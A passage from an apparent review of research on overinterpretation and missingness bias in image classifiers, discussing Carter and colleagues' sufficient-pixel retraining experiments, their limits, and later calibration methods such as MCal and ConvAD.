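Carter and colleagues anticipated the objection that their networks were just overconfident on strange pictures. They trained new networks on the selected pixels alone, with everything else set to zero, and tested them on the selected pixels of new pictures. To such a network, mostly empty pictures are normal. They also trained networks on the same number of randomly chosen pixels. These are the percentages of correct labels:

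| Network and share of pixels kept | Full pictures | Selected pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10, 5% | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, 5% | 95.2 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, 5% | 93.7 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet, 10% | 77.2 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet, 10% | 76.1 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns, which hold for new pictures even though people can't see them. This is a good answer to the objection that the network is merely overconfident. It is less conclusive about what the selected pixels contain, because for every picture, including the test pictures, they selected the pixels that best supported the original network's label, so the selection itself can reveal that label.

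Results with mixed architectures suggest that the choice of pixels passes on the selecting network's answer. A ResNet20 trained on pixels selected by a ResNet18 was 94.9% accurate, compared with 92.5% for a ResNet20 on full pictures. A ResNet18 trained on pixels selected by a ResNet20 was 92.5% accurate, below its usual 95.2%. In both cases, the accuracy roughly matches that of the network that selected the pixels. If the choice of pixels did not pass on that network's answer, it is hard to see how 5% of a picture could be more informative than the whole picture.

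Random pixels cannot convey the label in this way, so the last column of the table is the most informative. An ordinary Inception v3 labels fewer than 1% of photographs correctly from a random tenth of their pixels. After training on such pictures, the same architecture reaches 64.5%. The pixels already contained the information, but the ordinary network had never seen such pictures and could not use it. This supports Jain and colleagues. It also weakens the case that the selected pixels are special on ImageNet. When a prediction counts as correct if the right label is among the top five, Inception v3 does slightly better with random pixels (85.4%) than with selected ones (83.7%).

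A random tenth of a photograph still contains meaningful information. Its roughly 8,900 pixels are spread over the whole scene, and a square thumbnail 95 pixels wide has about as many. Its success shows that photographs contain a lot of repetition, but not that networks depend on patches of sky.

Carter and colleagues also concede that a network trained on selected pixels may use different features from one trained on full pictures. When they tested the networks trained on selected pixels with full CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy fell to between 21% and 42%. The retraining experiment therefore shows what a network can learn from these pixels, but not whether the original network used them when classifying the full picture.

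Carter and colleagues took the 5% fragments selected by one ResNet18, which labelled 94.8% of them correctly, and gave them to a second ResNet18 trained on the same data from different random starting values. The second network labelled 25.8% correctly. They infer that the data contain many different patterns and that each network happens to learn some of them. But Hase and colleagues would also predict this result if the response to fragments depended mainly on accidents of training. Both networks do equally well on full pictures, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

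Carter and colleagues found two partial remedies for overinterpretation. The first, averaging several networks, increased both the accuracy and the size of the sufficient sets, apparently because a set then has to be sufficient for all of the networks together. The second was to hide a random fifth of the pixels in every picture during both training and testing. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1 to 3 percentage points but raised it by about 5 or 6 on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged versions of the pictures. It also made the sufficient sets larger. As in the language models, a handful of inputs seems less likely to determine the output of a network trained with missing inputs. Some of the sets in ordinary networks are therefore probably tiny because those networks were not trained with hidden pixels.

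Carter and colleagues also found that correctly labelled pictures had larger sets than mislabelled ones, whereas Kelly and colleagues later found the reverse for all 15 of their networks. Among other differences, Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence and left out pictures that the network had labelled less confidently, while Kelly and colleagues required only the right label. Until someone runs both versions on the same networks, the size of a set is not a safe guide to whether the picture's label is correct.

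### What has been found since

Later researchers have mostly accepted that missingness bias is real and looked for ways to avoid it that take less computation. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more partly hidden photographs that transformers label correctly when the hidden tokens are left out, while ResNet-50 gives them plausible but wrong labels. ConvAD is a similar attempt for convolutional networks, which cannot simply skip part of a picture.

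*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) introduces MCal, which leaves the network unchanged and trains only a linear layer to correct its outputs. On medical images, texts and tables, MCal consistently reduced missingness bias and matched or beat methods that need more computation. The paper challenges the idea that the bias is a deep flaw that calls for retraining or a new architecture.

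If a linear correction is enough, much of the bias may be a predictable shift in the scores, such as a higher score for "maze" whenever large areas are black. Anyone looking for sufficient sets could then correct the scores before checking the label, but the resulting sets would explain the corrected classifier rather than the original. If a hospital already uses the original, it would still need to know whether the two give the same labels for ordinary scans. ConvAD has a proof that it keeps the original labels for uncovered pictures, but a retrained network generally has no such proof.
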